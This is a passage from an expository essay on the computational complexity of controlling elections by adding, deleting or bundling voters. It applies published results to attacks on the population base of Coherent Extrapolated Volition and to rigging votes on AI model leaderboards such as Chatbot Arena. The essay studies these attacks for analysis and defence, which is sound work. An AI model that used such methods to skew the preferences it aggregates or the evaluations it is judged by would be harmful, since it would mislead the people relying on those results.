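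Rankings can also work like approvals. Suppose each pool voter ranks *w* and one trio at the top, then many filler candidates who cannot win, and then the remaining pupils. Under Borda, being ranked above the filler instead of below it adds far more points than any change of position within the top four, so with suitable registered voters the exact-cover argument still works. A similar construction works for Bucklin.

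Blocking remains easy under most of these rules because the chair can consider one rival at a time. Under Borda or range voting, he adds the voters who give that rival the biggest advantage over *c*. A Bucklin ballot is a fallback ballot on which the voter has ranked every candidate, so any fast method for fallback also works for Bucklin.

According to *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011), fallback voting resists 20 of the 22 types of control that were standard at the time. This was the most that researchers had found in any natural rule with an easily computed winner. The two exceptions are blocking an alternative by adding voters and by deleting voters, so a designer who chose fallback for its broad resistance would still leave those two attacks easy to plan.

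Copeland and maximin are the only rules in the table that make blocking hard. *Control Complexity in Fallback Voting* (2010) lists Copeland among the few rules that resist every standard type of constructive control, but notes that it resists fewer types of destructive control. The destructive attacks it doesn't resist target the candidates, such as by deleting one, rather than the voters.

The teacher's problem also shows why blocking a winner is hard under maximin. Suppose *c* is winning with a score of 100, because exactly 100 voters prefer it to *x*, the opponent it does worst against. The only rival that could catch *c* is *d*, whose score is 99 because exactly 99 voters prefer it to each of nine pupils. The pool again has one voter for each willing trio, who ranks *d* above those three pupils but below the other six, and prefers *x* to *c*. Adding these voters can't raise *c*'s score,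 and it raises *d*'s score to 100 only if every pupil is in at least one added trio. Three additions can cover all nine pupils only if the trios don't overlap. Concentrating on one rival no longer makes the problem easy, because that rival has to improve in nine contests at once. Copeland creates the same difficulty, since a rival may need favorable results in many head-to-head contests.

### Rules that are hard to count

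Three well-known rules make control harder still. Dodgson's rule, described in 1876 by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates in the voters' rankings to become the Condorcet winner. Young's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest deletions of voters to beat or tie every rival. In the nine-voter election, B needs no deletions, A needs one and C needs three, so B wins. Kemeny's rule elects the candidate at the top of the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters. Each pair of candidates that a voter orders the other way counts as one disagreement.

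Finding the winner under any of these rules is itself hard. Twenty candidates have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings, any of which could be the best under Kemeny's rule. To prove that a candidate has won under Young's rule, one must show that deleting a certain number of voters is enough for that candidate and that deleting fewer is not enough for any rival. A list of deletions proves the first claim, but there is no known short proof of the second.

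Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008), in *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control*, point out that if the chair can add or delete zero voters, asking whether he can make *c* win is the same as asking whether *c* has already won. Control by adding or deleting voters is therefore at least as hard as determining whether a candidate has won.

Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems*, showed that control is typically harder in elections where even finding the winner is hard. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to harder problems. At its second level, a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time if it could also call on a machine that solved NP problems instantly. For control of these elections, the proof is a list of voters to add or delete, and checking it requires that machine to find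 the winner of the new election. Under Young's rule, a chair who deletes voters must choose whom to delete while allowing for all the hypothetical deletions that the rule then considers.

A problem is complete for the second level if it belongs there and every other problem at that level translates into it. Fitzsimmons and colleagues proved completeness for adding and deleting voters under Young's rule and for adding voters under a variant of Kemeny's. For Dodgson's rule and the usual form of Kemeny's, they proved it for changes to the candidates instead. They conjecture that all the standard types of control are complete for the second level under all three rules.

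This protection also makes elections harder to count honestly. An attacker has to solve a hard problem built on top of another hard problem, finding the winner, which whoever counts the votes must also solve at every election. An AI that combined billions of extrapolated volitions by Kemeny's rule would face that difficulty even if nobody tried to change the base.

### A rule built to resist everything

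Hemaspaandra and colleagues wanted a rule that is easy to count and resists all twenty types of control that were then standard. No such rule existed, so they built one by combining three others. Plurality resists attacks on the candidates, Condorcet voting resists constructive attacks on the voters, and an artificial rule they designed resists the remaining types.

The candidates' names, which a computer stores as numbers, determine which rule the hybrid uses. If every number leaves remainder 0 when divided by three, the hybrid uses, say, plurality. If every number leaves remainder 1, it uses Condorcet voting. Otherwise it uses the artificial rule. Any control problem that is hard under Condorcet voting is also hard under the hybrid, because one can rename the candidates so that every name's number leaves remainder 1.

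The hybrid uses the candidates' names to select a voting rule. Adding or deleting voters doesn't change those names, so it can't change which rule is used. If the selection depended on something in the first voter's ballot, a chair who deleted that voter might switch the election to a rule that is easier to control.

The drawback is that candidates' names can affect the result. If three candidates are numbered 1, 4 and 7, the hybrid uses Condorcet voting. Renumbering the last one as 8 makes it use the artificial rule instead, which may elect someone else from the same votes. In CEV, the AI's actions could depend on how somebody had labelled its options.

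When the candidates' names select plurality, the greedy algorithms for adding and deleting voters still work. The hybrid counts as resistant because some of its other elections are hard to control.

### Voters with different weights

CEV would weight wishes by their strength and clarity, so its extrapolation base resembles an election with weighted voters, such as a shareholder vote. Faliszewski and colleagues studied how an attacker could control such an election by adding or deleting up to *k* voters, regardless of their weights.

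With three candidates and voters of equal weight, control is easy under every rule in the table above. There are only a few possible ballots, so the chair only needs to decide how many voters with each ballot to add or delete. When voters have different weights, these counts are not enough, because two voters with the same ballot are no longer interchangeable.

Faliszewski and colleagues prove this for Borda with an election among *a*, *b* and *p*. Suppose the only registered voter has weight 15 and ranks them *b*, *p*, *a*, so *b* has 30 points, *p* has 15 and *a* has none. The pool has five voters with weights 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, who all rank them *a*, *p*, *b*. The chair may add all five and wants *p* to win or tie for first. Adding voters with total weight *L* gives *a* 2*L* points and *p* 15 + *L*, while *b* stays at 30. *p* needs *L* to be at least 15 to match *b*, and at most 15 to avoid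 falling behind *a*. The chair must therefore find voters whose weights add up to exactly 15, half the pool's total. The voters with weights 6 and 9 work, as do those with 3, 5 and 7. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete.

A proof using a similar election shows that weighted control is NP-hard under every rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, including Copeland and maximin. For any fixed number of candidates, weighted control remains easy under plurality, and so does preventing a candidate from winning under Borda and other rules that award points by position.

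The weighted results also show that creating voters can be an easier problem for an attacker than selecting them. Under Condorcet voting, a group that can choose its own ballots should put *p* first on all of them, and it is easy to check whether that is enough. Choosing from voters who already have preferences is NP-complete, even with three candidates. Someone who could create members of an extrapolation base would avoid this harder problem.

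That advantage depends on the rule. If every voter must approve exactly two of three or more candidates, weighted control is easy for a fixed number of candidates, but weighted manipulation is NP-complete. Each manipulator who approves *p* must also approve one of *p*'s rivals, and spreading those approvals so that no rival overtakes *p* is another problem of dividing weights.

### Combined attacks

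Real attackers can combine several methods. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) studies chairs who can add and delete voters, add and delete candidates, and bribe voters in the same election. A rule that is resistant to one of these attacks is also resistant to any combination that includes it, because the combined problem includes cases where the limits on the other attacks are zero. A rule that is immune to each of several attacks is immune to all of them together.

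Combining two methods of control can be hard even when each is easy alone, and Faliszewski and colleagues describe a voting rule for which this happens. Under plurality, control remains easy when the chair both adds and deletes voters. He adds as many of *c*'s supporters as he can, then deletes supporters of *c*'s rivals. In the election with 40 votes for A, 35 for B and 25 for C, he can make C win by adding eight C voters and deleting eight A voters and three B voters. C then has 33 votes, and A and B have 32 each. With only one method, he would have to add 16 voters or delete 27. If a single limit covers both additions and deletions, he can try every way of dividing it between them.

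Zorn examines what happens when the chair replaces voters, deleting some and adding the same number, and suggests that this could conceal the tampering because the size of the electorate doesn't change. In the same election, replacing three A voters with three B voters makes B the sole winner, just as bribing three A voters did earlier. An AI that checked its extrapolation base only by comparing the total with a census would miss this kind of attack.

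### Voters who come in bundles

So far the chair has been able to pick voters individually. In *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections*, Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues (2017) suppose instead that each voter brings others along in a bundle. For example, someone who hires a speaker to rouse a group pays once and gets the whole group. The chair's limit applies to the number of bundles, and the people in a bundle may support different candidates.

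Even plurality is hard to control when voters come in bundles, as the teacher's trios again show. A bundle can consist of four plurality voters, one who votes for *w* and three who each vote for a different pupil in a trio. Adding it changes the totals exactly as one approval ballot for *w* and those three pupils would. If the registered voters give each pupil *k* − 2 votes and the chair may add *k* bundles, he can make *w* the sole winner only by finding an exact cover.

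As with single voters, blocking a candidate tends to be easier than making one win. If no two bundles overlap, the chair can determine in polynomial time whether he can block a candidate, but determining whether he can make one win is hard. The same is true when bundles have at most three members and the ties are mutual, so that if Anna brings Belle, Belle also brings Anna. With only two candidates, however, both problems are easy for bundles of this kind.

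Blocking can become hard once large bundles overlap, even with two candidates. A person who belongs to two added bundles still has only one vote, so the chair must find a few bundles that together contain enough different supporters. Kellerhals and colleagues also proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably come close to the smallest number of bundles the chair must add to make a candidate win.

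Attacks on an extrapolation base would often add or remove people in bundles. A weapon that destroys a city kills everyone in it, whatever they would have wanted on reflection, and a policy that raises the birth rate adds children who won't all agree with the government that introduced it. An attacker limited to such methods would face a harder calculation than one who could choose individuals, even if the AI combined volitions by plurality.

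## How many people must be added or removed to change the result?

Computational hardness measures how difficult it is to choose which voters to add or delete, and that choice can be easy even when the attack needs an enormous number of them. Under plurality, a chair who wants B to win can easily work out whom to register, but if A leads B by a billion votes, he has to find more than a billion new B voters. Under Condorcet voting, choosing whom to add is computationally hard in general, yet in a close election one new voter may be enough. The size of an extrapolation base might therefore protect it even when the calculation is easy.

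### Enough newcomers always win

Suppose a group of voters would make *c* the sole winner if nobody else voted. Under most rules, adding enough exact copies of that group to an existing electorate makes *c* win, whatever the original voters want. Theorists treat this as an axiom, and *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) gives three names for it: Smith's Archimedean property (1973), Young's continuity (1975) and Myerson's overwhelming majority (1995). *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) compares it to a principle that a "large enough majority always gets its choice".

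Ties cause a small complication. If a group splits evenly between A and B and the rule breaks ties in A's favour, the group alone elects A. But if the existing electorate is a single B voter, B wins by one vote however many copies of the group join. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) therefore uses a weaker form of the axiom for rules that must always name a single winner. An attacker can avoid the problem by adding voters who all agree.

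No rule that obeys the axiom and treats all voters alike is immune to unlimited adding. The attacker finds a ballot that would elect *c* on its own and adds voters who cast it until *c* wins. This works against every electorate, even one that unanimously rejects *c*, whereas the earlier argument about immunity showed only that some electorate must be open to attack.

An attacker who can choose how the newcomers vote never needs many more of them than there are existing voters. With *n* existing voters, *n* + 1 newcomers who support only *c* are enough under plurality, approval, range, fallback, Bucklin, Condorcet, Copeland and maximin. Under Borda, the newcomers must also rank *c*'s rivals, so the attacker can cancel each existing ballot with a newcomer who ranks the alternatives in the opposite order, leaving them all tied, and then add one more voter who ranks *c* first.

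An attacker may need to add more voters if they are exact copies of himself than if he designs their preferences. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and everyone alive ranks B first and A last, while the attacker ranks A first and B second. Under Borda, each living person puts A nine points behind B, and each copy of the attacker closes that gap by only one point. He therefore needs just over nine copies per person, or about 75 billion for a population of 8.3 billion. Voters designed to rank A first and B last would reduce that to 8.3 billion and one, and Dr. Evil's trillion copies exceed both numbers.

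Some rules do escape, at a price:

- A constant rule always chooses the same alternative. Nobody can attack it by changing the electorate, because it ignores what everyone wants.
- A rule with a fixed dictator follows one named person. Newcomers have no effect, but neither does anyone else, and an attacker has only one person to capture or replace.
- A rule can give one group absolute priority and consult everybody else only when that group is indifferent. It gives up equal treatment, and the attacker's target becomes membership of the favoured group.
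- A rule can require unanimity before anything changes. One existing member can then hold out against a trillion newcomers, but one newcomer can also block what everyone else wants.

Yudkowsky's later version of CEV partly follows the priority rule. No number of newcomers to the wider base can override the contributors' veto. But newcomers can still change the proposal the contributors receive, and the contributors may let it through if they find it acceptable.

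### Close contests and clear leads

An attacker rarely needs to outnumber the existing voters, because their votes largely cancel out. If each of *n* people independently favours A or B with equal probability, the winner's lead in a majority vote is typically about √*n*, like the distance from the starting point after *n* random steps forwards or backwards. With 8.3 billion people, √*n* is about 91,000, and the lead is below 182,000 about 95% of the time.

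If each person instead has a 50.5% chance of favouring A, A's expected lead is 1% of the population, or 83 million, and random variation of about 91,000 hardly affects it. To make B win, the attacker must add roughly as many people as live in Germany. Most opinion polls could not detect a lean this small, but it makes the attack about 900 times as large.

The computer scientist Lirong Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, proved that much the same pattern holds for most familiar rules. He fixes the number of alternatives, assumes that each vote is an independent draw from one probability distribution, and lets the number of voters grow. The number of voters an attacker must add or delete then almost always falls into one of four classes:

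| Number needed | With 8.3 billion voters | When it happens in a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The attacker's side is already winning |
| Order √*n* | Roughly tens or hundreds of thousands | Neither side has an underlying advantage |
| Order *n* | Typically tens of millions to billions | The other side has an underlying advantage |
| Impossible | No number is enough | For example, nobody in the pool supports the attacker's side |

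"Order √*n*" means between √*n* divided by some constant and √*n* multiplied by it. The constant depends on the rule and the distribution but not on *n*. For control by adding voters, Xia assumes that the pool of voters who can be added is as large as the electorate, and the pool's votes may come from a different distribution.

The theorem covers what he calls integer generalized scoring rules. Under such a rule, each ballot adds whole numbers to a set of running totals, and the winner depends only on how the totals rank. Plurality, Borda, approval, Bucklin, Copeland and maximin are all rules of this kind. So is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places. Its running totals record how many first places each alternative would have after each possible set of eliminations.

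The proof compares these totals in pairs. Two totals with the same expected value differ by about √*n* by chance, while two with different expected values differ by an amount proportional to *n*. Because the gaps come in only these two sizes, an attacker needs either about √*n* voters, if reordering only the nearly equal totals is enough, or a number proportional to *n*, if a wide gap must be reversed.

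Dodgson's rule falls outside the theorem because duplicating every voter can change its winner. Xia also gives an artificial exception, in which B beats A only if B leads by at least *n* raised to a fixed power between one half and one. If that power is three quarters and the population of 8.3 billion is evenly divided, B's side needs about 27 million extra voters, which is far more than √*n* but only about 0.33% of the population.

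The theorem does not predict which of the four classes an election will fall into. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) estimates the chance that an attacker can change the result by adding or deleting up to *B* voters. If there are *n* voters and every ranking is equally likely, that chance is of order *B*/√*n* until *B* reaches about √*n*, after which it stops growing. The estimate holds for large electorates with at least three alternatives under plurality, Borda, Bucklin, maximin, the single transferable vote and several other rules. It also holds for Copeland, except in the version that gives no points for a tie. The attacker may add any ballots, not just those from a fixed pool, so the result fits manufactured voters well.

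Voters are not equally likely to hold every possible ranking in practice, and Xia partly relaxes this assumption. An imaginary adversary may give each voter a different distribution over rankings from a permitted set, choosing those that most help the attack. The estimate still holds if every ranking keeps some minimum probability and the permitted distributions can average out to a uniform one. The estimate then describes a worst case, and a real population with a clear preference would be much safer from attack.

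In a majority vote among 8.3 billion people who are each equally likely to favour A or B, adding 9,100 B supporters raises B's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. Adding 91,000 raises it to 84%, and adding 182,000 raises it to about 98%. If A has the 1% advantage, adding even 182,000 B supporters barely changes B's chance of winning.

Extreme goals require more people. Xia considers a coalition of *B* existing voters, out of *n*, who lie about their preferences to make the lowest-scoring alternative win under Borda and similar rules. With *m* alternatives, their chance of success is of order (*B*/√*n*) to the power *m* − 1. If *B* is a tenth of √*n*, that chance is of order one in a hundred with three alternatives and one in a billion with ten.

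The assumption that people's votes are independent doesn't suit CEV, which would model how people influence one another. Suppose humanity consists of 8,300 communities of a million people each, and everyone in a community ends up wanting the same thing. Even if each community is equally likely to favour A or B, the typical lead is about 91 communities, or 91 million people. Shared culture could therefore mean that an attacker must add or remove about as many people to change the result on an evenly balanced question as on one with a 1% lean. Extrapolation might increase the lead further if, as Yudkowsky hopes, people come to agree more as they learn more.

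An attacker who cannot choose individual victims would also have to kill more people than these figures suggest. Suppose A leads by 83 million votes, and the attacker can destroy only whole regions where 60% of people favour A and 40% favour B. Each death would reduce A's lead by an average of a fifth of a vote, so the attacker would have to kill 415 million people to erase it. Killing people at random would shrink the population without changing which side it favours.

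### When extra supporters do harm

More supporters do not always help. Consider a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the plurality winner otherwise, with 13 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, B |
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, A, C |
| 4 | C, B, A |

B beats A by eight to five, A beats C by nine to four, and C beats B by seven to six. There is no Condorcet winner, so A wins on first places, with five to B's four and C's four. Two more voters then join, both ranking A first, B second and C third. B still beats A, but now also beats C, both by eight to seven, so B is the Condorcet winner and wins the election. The new voters would have got their first choice by staying at home, which is why theorists call this the no-show paradox.

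The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no choice of fallback removes the problem. If a rule always picks one winner, and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, then with four or more alternatives and enough voters there are elections in which someone gets a worse result by voting honestly than by not voting. In the example here, the voter's favourite loses, but in other cases the voter might get a third choice instead of a second. Plurality, Borda and approval voting avoid the paradox because an honest ballot never gives a less preferred alternative more points than a more preferred one.

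Because of the paradox, adding more copies does not always help an attacker who copies himself. In the example, A still wins after one newcomer joins, but B wins after two. A third newcomer ties A and B head to head, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner and A wins again on first-place votes. An attacker who can design voters avoids this problem by making them rank B last.

The same example works in reverse for deletion. If all 15 people are in the base and B is winning, someone who wants A can make A win by killing two of A's own supporters. A guard who watched only for attacks on people who oppose A would miss this.

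### Votes on AI models

Public rankings of AI models provide real data on how few votes can change a result. On Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then computes the scores that make the recorded votes most likely under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an AI model with score *s* beats one with score *t* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*t* − *s*)).

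In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. The recalculation confirms every change they report, although a smaller set might sometimes have been enough. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two changed the top-ranked model.

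Their results for other data vary widely. The last column, added for comparison, gives the square root of the total:

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that changed first place | Square root of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 240 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 331 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 102 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 173 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 156 |
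| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 58 |

Xia's theorem does not cover these rankings, so the square root is only a rough comparison. Changing most of the leaders takes far fewer votes than that, partly because Bradley–Terry scores respond most to surprising results. If a model has a 95% chance of beating an opponent, one loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as one win raises it. The two decisive votes were losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was much harder to change because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges.

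The two-vote result is less alarming because the models that swapped places were both preview versions of GPT-4. Similar alternatives are likely to be nearly tied, and an attacker gains little by swapping them. A small attack on an extrapolation base would be dangerous only if two very different futures were nearly tied.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compares deleting votes with adding and reversing them. For a Chatbot Arena dataset of the same size, its method changed the leader with nine additions, five deletions or three reversals. This method is also approximate, and it used more deletions than Huang and colleagues' method did. On MT-bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, it found no successful set of additions, even when allowed to add votes equal to 5% of the total. Changing votes at random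 barely affected the overall ranking, so the attack depended on choosing which votes to change.

A stricter test required the challenger to overtake by a statistically clear margin, which took 13 times as many changes on average. Similarly, an attacker would have to work harder to bring about an action if an AI acted only on clear margins.

In those studies the researchers could see the whole dataset when they chose their changes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who casts new votes as comparisons arrive. They used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and did not vote on the live site. Any one model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker who votes only when the target appears may need more than 10,000 comparisons to raise it by one place. But scores are relative, so votes between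 other models also affect the target's rank, and an attacker who used this could improve that rank with hundreds of votes. In an idealised test where the attacker knew which models were answering, 20,000 votes raised the target by about ten places, compared with about four for the simpler attack.

The 100,000 honest votes cast during the attack reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records helped more, but even the strictest filter left the attacker with a gain of six or seven places.

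The number of votes already cast about one alternative can matter more than the overall total. In a simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a model in 129th place with 2,443 votes needed 126 favourable votes to rise one place and 1,246 to rise fifty. These figures exclude comparisons in which the model did not appear. The larger number is about half the votes the model already had, but a tiny part of a leaderboard with millions of votes.

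In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) connect these weaknesses to the Borda count, which earlier work had shown that Bradley–Terry scores implicitly follow. On a dataset of about 100,000 votes and 55 models, they found that 2,000 strategic votes could often raise a model by two or three places, and that up to 10,000 could raise some by as many as 20. They also found that adding candidates could raise a model's rank. In one case, adding ten copies of a rival that the model usually beat, but its competitors did not, raised it from 19th place to fourth. In CEV, the equivalent would be adding options for the AI to consider, which requires no new people.

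Outsiders can change what goes into a leaderboard without changing its rule, and the same is true of an extrapolation base. But a leaderboard vote compares only two of many alternatives, so a few unusual votes can have a large effect. A member of an extrapolation base would have wishes about all the options, and under a rule that weighted people equally, a surprising wish would count no more than an ordinary one. Fake votes also would not work on CEV, so an attacker would have to add minds that really wanted what he wanted.

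Leaderboard attackers can also see the current scores and stop when they have done enough. Someone attacking CEV would have no running total, and might not know whether he needed 91,000 newcomers or 83 million. If manufacturing minds takes few resources, he can make more than 8.3 billion without knowing how many he needs.

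## Does computational hardness protect elections in practice?

An attacker who cannot create voters has to choose which ones to add or delete, and under many voting rules that choice is NP-hard. Since 1989, researchers have hoped that this difficulty would protect elections.

Since no useful voting rule can prevent such attacks, early researchers, according to Faliszewski and colleagues, tried to make the attacks prohibitively hard to compute. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) explain the reasoning in *AI's War on Manipulation*. If the calculation is NP-hard, an attacker can do little better than guess, and is very unlikely to guess right before the count. They consider the threat particularly relevant where software agents vote, because such agents have the patience to analyse an election thoroughly and no moral objection to rigging it.

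This defence does not burden honest voters, since finding the winner under approval or Condorcet voting stays easy, and researchers still study it. In *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, Yang (2025) attributes much of the field's work to the belief that complexity is a robust barrier, but concedes that experimenters have often solved supposedly hard election problems quickly.

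### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness describes only the worst case. The hard elections might be common or very rare, and an attacker cares only about the election he wants to control.

Faliszewski and Procaccia illustrate the gap with the problem that made weighted Borda elections hard to control, splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. In the earlier example, the chair had to find voters with a total weight of exactly 15 among five whose weights were 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. He can go through the voters in turn and list every total he can reach. After the first voter the list is 0 and 3. After the second it is 0, 3, 5 and 8, and after the third it is 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. The fourth voter has weight 7, and adding this to 8 gives 15.

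The number of possible groups doubles with each voter, but the list of totals has at most 31 entries, because every total is a whole number from 0 to 30. With 1,000 voters and whole-number weights up to 100, the list has at most 100,001 entries, while the voters form about 10³⁰¹ groups. The method becomes too slow only when the weights are perhaps hundreds of digits long. If an AI graded the strength of people's wishes from 1 to 100, the weights would be small enough for an attacker to use this method quickly.

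Hardness proofs also rely on elections constructed for the purpose. Rothe and Schend (2013), in *Challenges to complexity shields that are supposed to protect elections against manipulation*, point out that such elections are unlikely to occur in real life. They also describe a theorem that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard problem correctly on all but a polynomial number of inputs of each length. The theorem still allows a method that rarely fails. There are about 10³⁰¹ inputs of 1,000 bits, and a method that failed on 10¹⁰⁰ of them would fail about once in 10²⁰¹ random tries.

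Finding the winner is usually easy even under some voting rules for which the problem is NP-hard. Under Dodgson's rule, for example, a simple greedy algorithm almost always finds the winner if rankings are random and the number of voters is much larger than the square of the number of candidates.

A rule that is hard to attack in most elections would give better protection. Faliszewski and Procaccia reviewed the search for a rule that would stop voters from lying in this way, and reported that all the evidence at the time pointed against it. One result they describe assumes that every ranking is equally likely, and finds that a voter who tries random lies has a non-negligible chance of hitting on one that helps. They considered the question open because real votes are far from random. The result also concerns lying rather than control, which researchers have mostly studied through special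 cases and experiments.

### Few alternatives

When voters have equal weight, the chair only has to decide how many voters with each ranking to add or delete, as in the earlier three-candidate elections. There are *m*! possible rankings of *m* candidates, which is six for three candidates, 24 for four and 120 for five.

Take the nine-voter election again, in which C leads A by one vote and trails B by three. The chair wants C to be the Condorcet winner. Let the chair add *x* voters who rank C first, *y* who rank A, C, B and *z* who rank B, C, A. Voters who rank C last can only do harm, so he ignores them. C wins if both of these conditions hold:

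- Against A: 1 + *x* − *y* + *z* is at least 1.
- Against B: −3 + *x* + *y* − *z* is at least 1.

Suppose the pool has two voters who rank C first and five of each of the other two types. With *x* = 2, the conditions require *y* − *z* to be exactly 2, so the smallest addition that works is the two C supporters and two voters who prefer A. If the pool had only one voter who ranked C first, *y* − *z* would have to be at most 1 and at least 3, so no selection would work.

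Problems of this form, with whole-number unknowns and linear conditions, are called integer programs. In 1983, the mathematician Hendrik Lenstra proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve them for any fixed number of unknowns, however large the numbers involved. Trying every combination is simpler and also takes polynomial time when the number of alternatives is fixed. Faliszewski and Procaccia use this approach for manipulation, where *n* manipulators ranking *m* alternatives can cast at most (*n* + 1)^(*m*!) different combinations of ballots. With three alternatives and a pool of 8.3 billion people, that formula gives about 3 × 10⁵⁹ combinations, whereas the integer program has six unknowns regardless of the pool's size.

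Ten alternatives can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so this approach soon becomes impractical. Under approval voting, though, the chair can ignore any rival that starts behind his target, because he adds only voters who approve the target, and such a rival can never overtake it. He only needs to classify the pool by which of the other rivals each person approves. If five rivals are level with the target or ahead of it, there are 32 types of voter, even in an election with a thousand alternatives.

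How much this helps someone attacking CEV depends on how the AI frames its choices. A decision about whether to permit one technology might have two or three alternatives, while a choice among complete plans for the future could have too many to list.

### Opinions along a line

People's preferences often have a structure that makes control easier. Suppose voters are choosing a tax rate, and each has a favourite and likes other rates less the further they are from it on either side. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black introduced the model in 1948. Under approval voting, each voter then approves an unbroken range of rates.

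Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) proved in *The Shield that Never Was* that approval voting loses its resistance to constructive control in such electorates, whether the chair adds or deletes voters. The exact-cover proof needs pool voters who approve the outsider and any three pupils. A class of 60 has 34,220 possible trios. If every voter must approve an unbroken block that includes the outsider, at most four of those trios remain, because the number of approved pupils on the outsider's left, from zero to three, determines the whole block.

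Their algorithm works outwards from the target. Suppose the chair wants a rate of 30% to win alone. His pool has two voters who approve 20% and 30%, one who approves 10%, 20% and 30%, and three who approve 30% and 40%. The approvals change as follows:

| Tax rate | At the start | After adding two voters for 20% and 30% | After adding one voter for 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
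| 20% | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **30%** | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 40% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The chair starts with the rates above his target, 30%. The nearest one with at least as many approvals is 40%. To pass it, he needs to add two voters who approve 30% but not 40%. Three people in the pool qualify, and he picks the two whose blocks extend least far towards the lower rates, since they help the fewest rivals there. He then turns to the lower rates, where 10% and 20% are tied with 30%. Adding one voter who approves 30% and 40% puts 30% ahead of both. If he had started with the voter who also approves 10%, he would have needed four additions instead of three.

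The algorithm remains fast when the input gives only the number of people who cast each distinct ballot, so it can handle a trillion identical voters.

Condorcet voting is also easy to control in a single-peaked electorate. An alternative wins if more than half the voters have their favourite at or below it and more than half have theirs at or above it. Suppose that of 100 people, 30 want a tax rate below 30%, 10 want exactly 30% and 60 want a higher one. The chair can make 30% the Condorcet winner by adding any 21 people who want less than 30%, without comparing them with one another.

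Faliszewski and colleagues call the single-peaked model extreme because many issues have more than one dimension, and a few mavericks may judge the alternatives by some other criterion. According to Rothe and Schend, a study of real preferences in Netflix film ratings found that single-peaked electorates were very rare. Some strategic voting problems also stay hard even when every voter is single-peaked.

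People's wishes about the whole future probably do not lie along a single line, so an attacker could not count on this shortcut against CEV. But a hardness proof that relies on arbitrary combinations of preferences is weak evidence that control is hard in a population where many of those combinations never occur.

### Experiments on random elections

In *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2018), Rothe and Schend tested how often a computer could solve NP-hard control problems in a limited time. The numbers of voters and candidates were each 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. They generated 500 elections for each of the 36 pairings, or 18,000 for each combination of control type, voting rule and way of generating votes.

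They generated votes in two ways. In one, every ranking was equally likely. In the other, which they call Two Mainstreams, they drew two ballots at random to represent two camps, such as liberals and conservatives. Each voter had a one-third chance of belonging to each camp and a one-third chance of voting some other way. For fallback voting, they also chose at random how many candidates each voter approved.

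The chair could delete up to a third of the voters, or add up to that many from a pool as large as the electorate. The program first checked for simple signs that control was impossible, such as the target coming last on every ballot. It then sorted the voters by how much they helped or hurt the target and searched the permitted sets of voters, starting with the most promising. Running on an ordinary desktop with 8 gigabytes of memory, it stopped after ten minutes if it had found no answer.

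The second and third columns below give the share of elections the program solved, either by finding a successful attack or by showing that none existed. The other two give the range in how often it found an attack, from the least controllable combination of voters and candidates to the most.

| Rule and attack | Solved, random rankings | Solved, Two Mainstreams | Attack found, random rankings | Attack found, Two Mainstreams |
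|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback, adding voters | 87% | 87% | 4–99% | 1–41% |
| Fallback, deleting voters | 84% | 88% | 2–97% | 1–39% |
| Bucklin, adding voters | 89% | 94% | 2–99% | 1–41% |
| Bucklin, deleting voters | 89% | 93% | 2–100% | 1–42% |

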